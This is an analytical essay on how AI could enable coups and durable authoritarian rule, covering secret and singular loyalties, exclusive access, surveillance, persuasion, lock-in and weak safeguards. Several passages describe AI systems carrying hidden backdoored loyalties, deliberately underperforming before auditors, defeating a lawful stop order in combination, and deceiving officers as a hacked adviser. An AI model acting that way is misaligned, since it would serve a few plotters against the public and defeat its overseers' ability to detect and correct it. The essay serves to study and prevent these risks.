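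*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) argues that Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth were in Ghana. In Japan in 1936, a rebellion by junior officers was gaining support until the emperor, whom soldiers considered divine, ordered the army to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station, but President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through a mobile phone and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. These cases fit a looser version of Singh's theory, in which beliefs about who will win depend partly on whom people respect, but robots would respond to the authority of an emperor or a crowd only if someone had trained them to.

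Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could weaken this protection by making soldiers unnecessary.

Fewer helpers would also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose that everyone who knows about a plot has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it (an invented figure), independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is then

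0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent with 100 people

0.95⁵ ≈ 77 per cent with five people

A plotter who replaced 95 of the 100 people with AI would gain a great deal before any machine had fired a shot.

### Three ways AI could replace supporters

Forethought describes three risk factors. *Singular loyalty* means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or a very small group. *Secret loyalty* means that someone has deliberately given an AI system a hidden disposition to serve one actor's interests. *Exclusive access* means that a few people can use much more powerful AI than anyone else.

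| | Singular loyalty | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI must be able to do | Replace soldiers, officials or AI researchers | Serve a hidden master without auditors noticing | Outdo top experts in fields such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy |
| Where it must be in use | The armed forces, the government or an AI company | First an AI company, then the government or armed forces | Inside one AI project |
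| Who is best placed | Heads of state, commanders, company leaders within their own firms | Leaders of AI companies | Leaders of AI companies, or officials who control a project |

### Machines that openly obey one leader

Heads of state have respectable reasons to ask for obedient military AI. They are often the formal commanders of the armed forces, and a weapon that can refuse its commander's orders sounds dangerous. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority, and when the two conflict, some of the robots obey the head of state.

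The law might not prevent this. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview, Davidson told Filan that the framers of the American constitution never considered a robot army. He thinks an army of robots that obeyed only the president would clearly violate the spirit of the constitution, but he can't be sure that its text forbids one. Existing military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators to decide whether an order is legal. If an army kept AI that works this way but removed the operators, nobody would be left to make that decision.

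A small group trying to seize a government would not need every military AI system to be loyal to it. Davidson thinks 10 per cent might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, just as a few soldiers have been enough when the rest of an army stayed in barracks. Training military AI to stay out of political disputes could therefore help whoever controlled the systems that did intervene.

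It is also hard to say what the machines should do instead. Courts and presidents sometimes disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may have only the information its commander gives it. An AI that refused every doubtful order would be a poor weapon, so generals have a legitimate reason to oppose training it to refuse.

### Hidden loyalties and the evidence for them

The leader of an AI company has no authority over the army, so AI that was openly loyal to him would give him little power outside the company. Forethought warns that he could use secret loyalty instead. If AI had replaced the company's researchers and obeyed him, he could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would help design later ones, and an army might eventually buy systems descended from them. He could do all this without any other person knowing.

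Experiments support part of this account. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden behaviour that appeared only in certain circumstances, and standard safety training failed to remove it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. Three teams identified the aim, and the one that failed could only talk to the model, without access to its inner workings or training data.

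These results show that a model can hide something and that ordinary training may not remove it, but not that anyone can build a loyalty that lasts for years and adapts to new situations. Forethought distinguishes such a loyalty from a few abnormal responses chosen in advance. In April 2025 it thought that the deception in existing models was basic and easy to discover, and that anyone who tried to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model would find it very hard to avoid notice. The second experiment suggests, however, that detection depends on how much access auditors have, and the company under suspicion may control that access.

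Detection tools will improve too, so an investigator might uncover a secret loyalty years later by testing a stored copy of the model with a method that didn't exist when the company trained it. Training records could also expose the plot. Davidson told Filan that company leaders might therefore judge the risk too high until quite late in AI's development. A president who openly demands loyalty doesn't face this risk of exposure.

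Employees are another obstacle to a coup. Davidson expects that if a company told its staff about one, someone would reveal it. Many people work on each model, and some of them move to rival firms. This protection is strong for now, but it depends on companies needing those people. Automating AI research would cut costs, but it would also remove employees who could expose a coup.

### Keeping the best AI for a few

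A small group with exclusive access to the most capable AI could ask it for help with weapons, hacking or political strategy while its opponents relied on weaker systems. This wouldn't require any AI in the army or the civil service.

A mild form of this already exists. Anthropic built Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 but released it in June. Companies also keep versions of their models that lack the usual refusals, for use in their own research. In 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and chose which outside organisations could use it to repair their software. That decision was probably sensible, but it meant one company determined who could prepare for a new kind of attack.

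Forethought noted in 2025 that companies had no duty to tell the public how capable their internal models were. A company whose leaders controlled all the testing could hide a large advantage, especially if a model secretly loyal to them deliberately did badly in front of outsiders. The delay between building and releasing models means outsiders see new systems late, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used that time to gain political power.

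Rival AI projects are the most obvious check on a seizure of power. If several companies have equally good AI, a government or a newspaper can turn to one for help against another. Two suppliers could examine each other's models for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI steer a robot and give another's the ability to switch it off. Competition has grown in some respects. According to figures Forethought cites, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than 20 have since.

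Forethought still expects fewer companies to be developing the most advanced AI. Each year, the cost of training the best models was rising about 2.5-fold, while the computing power needed to match an older model was falling threefold. Latecomers can therefore match last year's AI more easily than this year's. A government might also merge the leading projects for national security, as a US congressional commission has proposed.

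Rivals give less protection when AI progresses faster. Davidson estimated a 40 per cent chance that, in the four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A company four months behind could then face a gap like the one between GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, and ChatGPT. A four-month lag would matter much less if progress stayed steady.

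### How each risk factor worsens the others

An executive who has the singular loyalty of his company's AI researchers can order them to build secret loyalties into systems used outside the company. Exclusive access to the best AI makes both kinds of loyalty easier to exploit. A president with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems past the legislature, or which of the army's existing machines would go along with a coup. An army is unlikely to train robots for coups, but it might train them to obey orders without anyone knowing whether they would obey an order to join one. A plotter who could find out would run a much smaller risk.

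Secret loyalty can also give one person exclusive access to a model's full capabilities. If every ministry used a model that secretly gave him its best work and everyone else slightly worse advice, he would have an advantage nobody else could see.

Because of these links, the chances of the three are not independent, and blocking one can weaken the others. For example, a company that kept many human researchers would make a secret loyalty harder to plant, even if it took no other steps to prevent coups.

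### How many AI workers one project could run

Forethought estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of an AI that thinks as fast and as well as a person. The estimate starts from a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the company would have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, an AI chip that was widely used in 2025. Each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the company would get about 40 per cent of that in practice:

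10⁸ × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 8 × 10²² ≈ 10²³ operations per second

Estimates of how much computation a human brain does range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI needs as much as a brain to do the same work, the number of copies lies between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = one million

and

10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = ten billion

AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year, nearly five times as many as the average American worker, so these copies would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers.

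The top of this range is ten thousand times the bottom. Forethought leans towards the top because it expects AI to become more efficient than the brain. At the bottom, the company's AI would equal only a quarter of the world's researchers, and the company would have to stop serving customers to use all of it. But a coup might not need that many workers. With 1 per cent of its computing power, the company would have the equivalent of 50,000 workers at the bottom of the range and 500 million at the top. Even 50,000 experts who worked without sleep and never talked to journalists would be more help than any past conspirator has had.

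The weakest assumption is about the quality of the AI's work, since even a billion copies of a mediocre strategist may produce only mediocre plans. Davidson and his co-authors say that all three risk factors require AI much more capable than the systems of 2025.

Progress since then has been uneven. By 2026 models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, but Anthropic still thought one of its best models couldn't replace the rarest weapons experts. Davidson expected AI to gain abilities in roughly this order. Training works well where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, but feedback on political strategy is slow and confusing. Fighting and factory work are a further step because they also require robots.

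The workforce in the estimate will therefore probably arrive in stages. Coups that rely on hacking or office work could become possible years before coups that need an army of robots.

### Turning an automated army on its government

In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to…*, Davidson describes three paths to power. In the first, plotters use the state's own automated forces. These machines might openly obey one commander, be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, or be hacked.

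Forethought argues that if one AI project were far ahead, its models might design most military systems and reuse the same software, so a few flaws could affect nearly all of them. This is its reply to the objection that armies use too many different systems for anyone to hack enough machines at once. In its scenario, a president keeps the best hacking AI for himself and a few officials, and uses it to disable part of the robot army and command the rest. This requires exclusive access to the AI, but the robots don't have to be designed to be loyal to him.

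Armies buy equipment slowly and test it carefully, which is a serious obstacle to a company leader who wants to plant a secret loyalty in military AI. Davidson told Filan that hundreds of specialised systems, rather than one general-purpose model, would probably steer drones. The loyalty would have to survive in every system that mattered while contractors and security officers reviewed the designs. Those officers already look for Chinese sabotage and might also find a company's. Davidson considers it an open question whether anyone could overcome these obstacles.

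Slow procurement is less of an obstacle to a president, who can demand that a weapon's official design include obedience to the president. Procurement might also speed up. If AI improved weapons every few months, an army that took ten years to approve each one would fall behind its enemies, and in a war its leaders would be tempted to skip the tests. So an army's caution in peacetime is weak evidence of how it would behave in a crisis.

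AI systems that pass their tests individually may still not be safe together. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) analysed an imagined set of five AI agents that run computing infrastructure for a state. From the normal starting point, no single agent could defeat a lawful order to stop a program, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents could. They calculated this by hand for one invented design, ran no experiment, and say that the result doesn't demonstrate any political outcome. It is still a reason to test such systems as a group.

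Plotters could also use AI to deceive human soldiers. Forethought imagines an army whose officers nearly all consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack the adviser and make it tell every officer at once that the coup has the army's support. Past plotters made such announcements over the radio, but this one would reach each officer privately from a source he trusts. The Turkish case shows how the plan could fail, since officers can phone each other and a president can still appear on a screen. The plan would work best if the coup were over within hours.

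### Building a private army

The second path is to build a private army instead of using the state's forces. Nobody can do this in secret today, because it takes thousands of people several years. If AI could design the weapons and robots could build them, the work might go much faster and involve very few people who could report it.

Forethought thinks a head of state could misuse procurement rules to build a personal guard. A company leader might start with lawful factories and robots, become enormously rich, and switch to making weapons only when the government tried to break up the company. Antitrust cases can take years, so the government might act too late.

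Companies have helped overthrow governments, as when American fruit companies backed coups in Central America. But arms manufacturers have not used their own fighter planes to seize power. According to Davidson, this is because they would need soldiers to operate the weapons and because a state buys from several suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a company far ahead in AI might become a state's only supplier.

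This path still requires the most from AI. It needs excellent robots, huge factories and a lead that lasts until the weapons are ready. Factories are also easy to see, even if nobody inside them leaks information, so the plan could succeed only if the government ignored many warning signs or was unable to act on them. Davidson says the fastest versions rely on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligent AI, and Forethought considers it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to build an army directly than to start with ordinary industry.

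### An elected leader who removes the checks

On the third path, a leader who already holds office removes the limits on his power one at a time. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. He and his successor filled the courts with supporters and weakened the legislature, and by 2020 most observers considered the country authoritarian. Powell and Thyne's historical counts of coups exclude such "self-coups", which may be the kind that matters most in a democracy.

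AI could help a president at each stage of seizing power. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let him investigate every opponent's taxes or enforce every minor regulation against a hostile newspaper. He could use obedient AI to replace officials who object. If taxes on AI companies funded the state, he would also depend less on the prosperity of ordinary citizens. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil become less accountable to voters.

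A leader on this path can act openly and stop when he meets too much resistance. He also may not need AI that is better than every human expert, since the surveillance systems that governments built with commercial models in 2026 already did the work of many analysts. This path could therefore begin earliest, but AI's contribution would also be hardest to separate from ordinary politics, since democracies can weaken without AI, as Hungary's did.

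The need for legitimacy limits a president more than it would limit a general. He has to keep winning elections, or at least keep enough people believing that he has a right to rule. Davidson expects that even a president with a robot army would use as little force as possible, sending protesters home instead of shooting them, so that people would keep treating his government as normal. In Ghana, a military government once gave way to civilians because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. Such pressure works because a ruler needs people's cooperation. AI could reduce that need, but only after spreading through much of the economy, so legitimacy should remain a strong check early on this path.

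Other states could also react. If a country rents its AI from abroad, its suppliers could refuse to sell to a leader who was dismantling democracy, or sell him only systems that would not help him do it. Davidson thinks this would only delay some rulers, because China might eventually sell them what American companies would not. Foreign pressure would have even less effect on the country with the best AI, which has its own supply and may be able to threaten anyone who objects. Forethought worries most about a coup there, since its leaders might go on to dominate other countries.

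### How likely such a coup is

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10 per cent and called the figure "very made up". He thought that AI development would probably stay in a few hands and that company leaders would probably use it to gain some extra influence. He was less sure that anyone would take a flagrantly illegal step, or that the plan would then work. He gave each of these about a 40 per cent chance, which makes

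0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent

before allowing for anything else that might go wrong. He added that the total should perhaps be higher than 10 per cent, because either a company or the government might attempt a coup.

The figure is best read as meaning that the risk of an AI-enabled coup is not negligible, but that a coup is not the expected outcome. No past case is similar enough to test the figure. History suggests starting with a low probability for military coups in rich democracies and a higher one for elected leaders removing checks on their own power. It offers little evidence about companies seizing power.

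Davidson gave AI takeover about the same probability. He ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance, behind AI takeover and ahead of biological attacks by terrorists, though he had not studied the comparison in depth. He argued that powerful people have every reason to help stop terrorists, but a coup might appeal to the people who control AI.

He considers the danger greatest in countries such as China and Russia, whose rulers have already removed most of the checks that an elected leader would have to overcome. Obedient AI there would mainly make the current rulers harder to remove, rather than bring a new group to power.

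## Whether AI-backed rule would last

How bad a dictatorship is compared with human extinction depends largely on how long it lasts. People who outlive a dictatorship can rebuild, as Germans did after 1945, but nobody can recover from one that never ends. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones by whether recovery is possible. They count both extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential.

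To be comparable with extinction, the regime would also have to rule the world or decide what everyone else could do, because otherwise the rest of humanity would carry on.

Entrenched control is rule that revolt, elections, defection or the ruler's death cannot realistically end. No modern dictatorship has demonstrably achieved it. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Hitler's rule lasted less than 13 years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China's government loosened its control after Mao. He asks whether these short lives were "inherent or accidental". Totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk if they were inherent, but it is one of the most important to prevent if they were luck.

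He gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He admitted in Econlib (2008) that this involved guesswork.

### How small the chance of falling must be

Suppose that a regime has the same chance *h* of falling every year. Its chance of lasting *t* years is then (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

| Chance of falling each year | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
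|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost nil |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose also that the 5 per cent in the top row comes equally from revolt, defection by insiders, a failed succession, economic failure and defeat by a foreign power. If AI removed four of these dangers, the regime would last about 100 years on average instead of 20. That would be terrible for several generations, but it would not be permanent. To last thousands of years, a regime would need protection against all five.

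### Revolt and facial recognition

Surveillance can stop a revolt early by exposing the organisers and frightening everyone else. The best evidence on whether AI helps with this comes from China, where *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. The study used 9,267 episodes of unrest and almost 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

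The police bought more AI in the three months after unrest, so a simple comparison would be misleading: the places with the most AI would often be those with the most protest. The researchers therefore used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a local protest goes ahead, whatever software the police own. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick out the weather that best predicted unrest, then checked whether such weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

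Protest-friendly weather raised unrest less where the police had more AI. Where they had an average amount, one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) more protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. One standard deviation more AI reduced that effect by a quarter. Having more of both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, although cameras alone didn't reduce it. AI bought by other local agencies made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from having a richer or more modern local government. A year after buying AI, police forces also hired fewer people, and more of their recruits worked at desks.

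The margin of error around the estimate of a quarter runs from almost nothing to about half. The estimate also comes from protests that might or might not happen depending on the weather. People who would protest even in a thunderstorm are a bigger threat to a government. In November 2022, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Beraja and colleagues say their findings don't mean that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

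Other governments are buying similar tools. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March 2026 study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes Russia's Oculus system, which automatically finds and filters forbidden text online, and Iranian agencies' use of software to estimate public opinion. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites the international market in surveillance technology as evidence that authoritarian practices aren't confined to dictatorships.

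Spending doesn't show that the tools work. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), the researcher Steven Feldstein doubted the abilities of the systems then in use and noted that rival security agencies often fail to share data. Language models have improved a lot since then, but better models don't make agencies share their data.

### From a list of suspects to an arrest

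Even accurate surveillance produces more suspects than a government can easily deal with. A country of 100 million people might have 10,000 who are plotting against the government. A system that catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of everyone else would name 9,900 plotters and about a million innocent people, so only about one suspect in a hundred would be guilty.

AI analysts could shorten the list of suspects by reading each person's messages, as state users have already had Claude do. A cruel government might skip this step and arrest everyone on the list. But arresting a million people would take many police officers and prison guards, and it would give a million families a reason to hate the government.

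*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who enforce can shirk, defect or disobey. In East Germany in 1989, for example, the secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and a huge network of informers to watch 16 million people. The Stasi knew that a large demonstration was coming in Leipzig on 9 October. About 70,000 people marched, the security forces didn't shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better information would hardly have helped, because the government lacked people willing to act on it.

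Today's AI makes revolt harder but not impossible. Robots that could patrol streets, make arrests and fire on a crowd would change that, because protesters would no longer have soldiers to win over.

### Propaganda

A ruler needs less force if people believe him, and AI can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in a text chat and rate it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions, although the debaters had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers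 at raising money for charity.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also reports that AI was more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

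The people in such experiments have agreed to discuss a political topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied ordinary chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, whenever it was relevant to the conversation, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

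The eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure, based on three questions, detected a covert effect, but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to raise basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about economics. But people who did encounter the arguments moved only slightly further, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained case. Some users also sensed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and on average the group rated it as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

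These results are reassuring about a company that secretly tries to steer its customers, because they can leave if it pushes harder. They are less reassuring about a dictatorship, which could ban rival chatbots and require students, soldiers and officials to have openly political conversations with its own. The 21-point result may be more relevant there than the 1-point one.

The basic income study probably still overstates what compulsory propaganda could do. The researchers chose that topic because few Americans have firm views on it, whereas people living under a dictator usually have a view of him. They would also know who was behind the chatbot and might say whatever kept them safe. The effects may also fade. In a related test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later.

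Another experiment suggests that AI is better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but that conversations meant to strengthen those beliefs did not work. Doubt could be enough to prevent protests, since people are less likely to take the risk if they aren't sure what is true or whether their neighbours agree. It would be much less useful to a ruler who needs soldiers to fight for him.

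### Defection by insiders

Government insiders have overthrown more dictators than popular uprisings have. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two-thirds, while popular uprisings removed 32.

Today's AI can help a ruler watch his generals by reading their messages and tracking whom they meet. This makes plotting harder, but the head of the intelligence service that runs the surveillance is well placed to take over. An AI army that obeyed only the ruler would protect him much more, because a general couldn't bring its troops over to the other side.

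### The ruler's death

Caplan considers succession the key to how long totalitarian rule lasts. A ruler's death doesn't usually end his regime, and North Korea has passed power from father to son twice. But the heir may be less ruthless. In a later Econlib post (2010), Caplan argues that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation "weren't evil enough to retain power", and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and survived. His explanation leaves out the economic trouble that made Gorbachev want reform, but it helps explain why a state with so many soldiers and police gave way so easily.

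Surveillance does little to solve the problem of succession, because it can show what an heir says and does but not how he will behave once nobody is above him. More capable AI might solve it in two ways. Faster medical research could keep a ruler alive for much longer. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* includes this among the dangers Caplan describes. Or the ruler could leave power to an AI system that shared his goals and never died.

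In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine whether AI could cause lock-in, in which some feature of society, such as who rules or which values the law enforces, becomes fixed for a very long time. They argue that human institutions drift because people die, forget and reinterpret what their founders wanted. An AI system is digital, so its owners could store exact copies in many places and use error correction to repair any damage. If later AI systems disagreed about what the founder meant, they could restart an old copy and ask it. The three conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it faced no outside enemy strong enough to stop it.

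The argument depends on people learning to build AI that reliably keeps the goals they give it. A small error in those goals might be harmless for a decade but could matter a great deal over a thousand years, and perfect copying would preserve it. A ruler might also hesitate to fix his goals in advance, because he could change his mind. He might hesitate to create a successor, too, because it might take power before he dies.

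The conclusion is about what technology could make possible, not what is likely. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who had cited earlier notes by Riedel, called lock-in a weak point of his own case for the importance of this century and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* began with a request for any plausible way that oppression could last more than a hundred generations. One person replied that a world government might use genetic engineering to make people docile, which is far beyond what any government can do now.

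### Strikes, stagnation and war

Workers can force a government to compromise by stopping work. Strikes that began in the shipyards made Poland's communist government recognise the Solidarity trade union in 1980. Today's AI would not have helped the government resist, because it could not have done the shipyard workers' jobs. If AI and robots did most of the work, a strike would disrupt little and the government could ignore it.

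Economic decline is a slower danger. Autocracies may discourage invention because inventors fear that the state will seize what they build. Beraja and colleagues found the opposite in one industry. Two years after a facial-recognition company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it was producing about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Such contracts also tripled the likelihood that a company would start exporting. The police supply data and money that help these companies improve, so repression and innovation can support each other. But surveillance companies sell what the government most wants, so the finding is weak evidence about industries that officials neglect or distrust.

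Foreign armies ended Hitler's regime in 1945 and the Khmer Rouge's in 1979. A dictatorship with nuclear weapons is already fairly safe from invasion. A lead in AI might protect a dictatorship without them from its neighbours, but not from a stronger power. Ruling the whole world would require either a decisive military advantage, which nuclear deterrence makes hard to get, or an agreement among the strongest states. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a locked-in institution would be safe if most of the world's military and economic powers agreed to create and defend it.

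### How AI could weaken a ruler

Some researchers doubt that AI favours dictators overall. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* argues that autocracies "are not simply collecting a dividend" from AI, and that its effects depend on each country's institutions and civil society. AI could make a ruler's position more fragile in at least four ways.

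AI that learns from people's behaviour may overestimate a ruler's support, because people who know that the state is watching pretend to be loyal. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, called a mass rally in December 1989 because he expected the crowd to cheer. It booed him, and he was dead within a week. AI might have warned him, since people find it harder to fake their purchases, movements and private messages than their applause. An AI adviser would also have no career reason to hide bad news. But officials would still choose much of the data it received, and a ruler who punished unwelcome answers could easily end up with a system trained to flatter him. AI is therefore more likely to help a ruler find plotters than to show him that his policies are failing.

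**Dependence on engineers.** A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines needs engineers to maintain and update them. One engineer could disable a system that had replaced thousands of soldiers, or secretly program it to serve someone else. However, a ruler can watch, pay and threaten 50 engineers much more easily than half a million troops. If AI took over the engineering, he would no longer need the engineers, but nobody would be left who could tell him whether the machines would keep obeying him.

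**Rivalry over command.** A general who wants to take over an ordinary army has to persuade many other officers. If one set of passwords controlled an army of robots, he would only have to steal the passwords. The ruler could require several people to approve any change, but those people could then combine against him. This is a strong reason to think that individual rulers would remain insecure. It is a much weaker reason to expect a return to free elections, because the winner of each coup would inherit the same robots and surveillance.

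**Freer competitors.** Caplan argues that totalitarian states face a dilemma as long as other kinds of state exist. If they keep their future leaders from seeing the outside world, they fall dangerously behind, but leaders who see it may lose faith in the system. AI could ease this dilemma by letting a government copy foreign technology without sending its brightest students abroad. The government would still have to compete with countries where scientists can criticise official plans and companies can abandon bad ones. AI that did all the research would reduce that disadvantage, though a ruler could still choose the wrong goals for it.

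Competition can also make countries less free, if frightened democracies copy their rivals' surveillance. Competition protects people only while some free countries remain, so Caplan regards movement towards world government as the greatest political danger, even when its supporters hope to prevent other catastrophes. A single world state might never have to fight a war, but its citizens would have nowhere to flee and no freer country to compare it with.

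## Whether safeguards reach governments and company leaders

If AI-backed rule would be hard to end, it matters whether anything could stop a few people from establishing it. AI companies have spent years building safeguards against misuse, but they designed most of them to control customers, not governments with their own models or chief executives who can use their company's models directly.

### Whom each safeguard binds

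The table shows how the main safeguards affect three kinds of user. Classifiers are separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers.

| Safeguard | Outside customers | A government that buys the model | Leaders of the company that built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Stop most people | Work only if the government's version keeps them | Staff can use or train a version without them |
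| Classifiers | Stop most people | Depend on the version sold | Leaders can have them switched off |
| Account bans | Slow people down | Useless once the model runs on government computers | No effect |
| Identity checks | Screen out some criminals | No effect, since the company knows the buyer | No effect |
| Security of the model's parameters | Stops most thieves | May not stop a skilled intelligence agency | Works only if executives can't override it |
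| Contract terms | Give grounds for a ban | Depend on the courts and the government's honesty | No effect |
| Audits | Test whether other safeguards work | Reach only what officials let auditors see | Could expose a hidden loyalty, given enough access |
| Law | Police and courts enforce it | Courts can enforce it, but a government may change it | Works as long as the government enforces it |

A state that trains its own models or downloads open-weight ones escapes all of these except its own laws.

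Safeguards can be much weaker for a government than for the public, as they are in Anthropic's products. The public version of Claude has trained refusals, classifiers that can intervene during a conversation, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for American national security users, has a monitoring program that only records a risk score for each request. The program can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, the usage policy for the military also allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

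Company leaders face even fewer limits. Technical staff often retrain models for research, and Forethought points out that any retraining could produce a version that ignores the rules. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use the most advanced AI before anyone else could, and found that governance of such use "appears absent". They also reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, courts could read "deploy" broadly enough to cover a company's own use of its models. Existing law might therefore already apply to such use, though a company could dispute that reading.

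Refusals and classifiers also work less well against coups than against biological weapons. A request for help growing a dangerous virus is suspicious by itself, but a request for advice on emergency powers could come from any government lawyer. Some plots would also show up only across many conversations, so Forethought recommends that companies keep records of use and review them later, with information about each user's job. A chief executive could evade this review if the reviewers answered to him.

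### The trade-off between restriction and concentration

Keeping a powerful model away from terrorists means giving it to fewer people, and each of those people gains an advantage over everyone else. Suppose that *n* organisations have a dangerous model. Each year, each has a 0.5 per cent chance of letting terrorists get hold of it, and a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power with it. Each of the other organisations has a 50 per cent chance of stopping such an attempt. All these figures are invented. Then

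chance of a leak = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

chance of a successful seizure ≈ *n* × 0.05 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

| Organisations with the model | Leak to terrorists | Successful seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 9.5% | Almost nil |

If the two outcomes are equally bad, five is the safest of these numbers. A second organisation doesn't help here, because it could stop a plot but could also start one. The example assumes that the organisations act independently. If all five answered to the same president, he could order the other four not to interfere, and the risk of a seizure of power would be much closer to the figure in the top row.

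How widely to share AI also depends on what it can do. Forethought would share strategic advice widely, because an opposition party needs it as much as a president does. It would give hacking abilities first to people who protect important systems. It would not share military abilities widely, and would have several government bodies oversee them.

Anthropic roughly followed this advice for hacking with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the model for defensive work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

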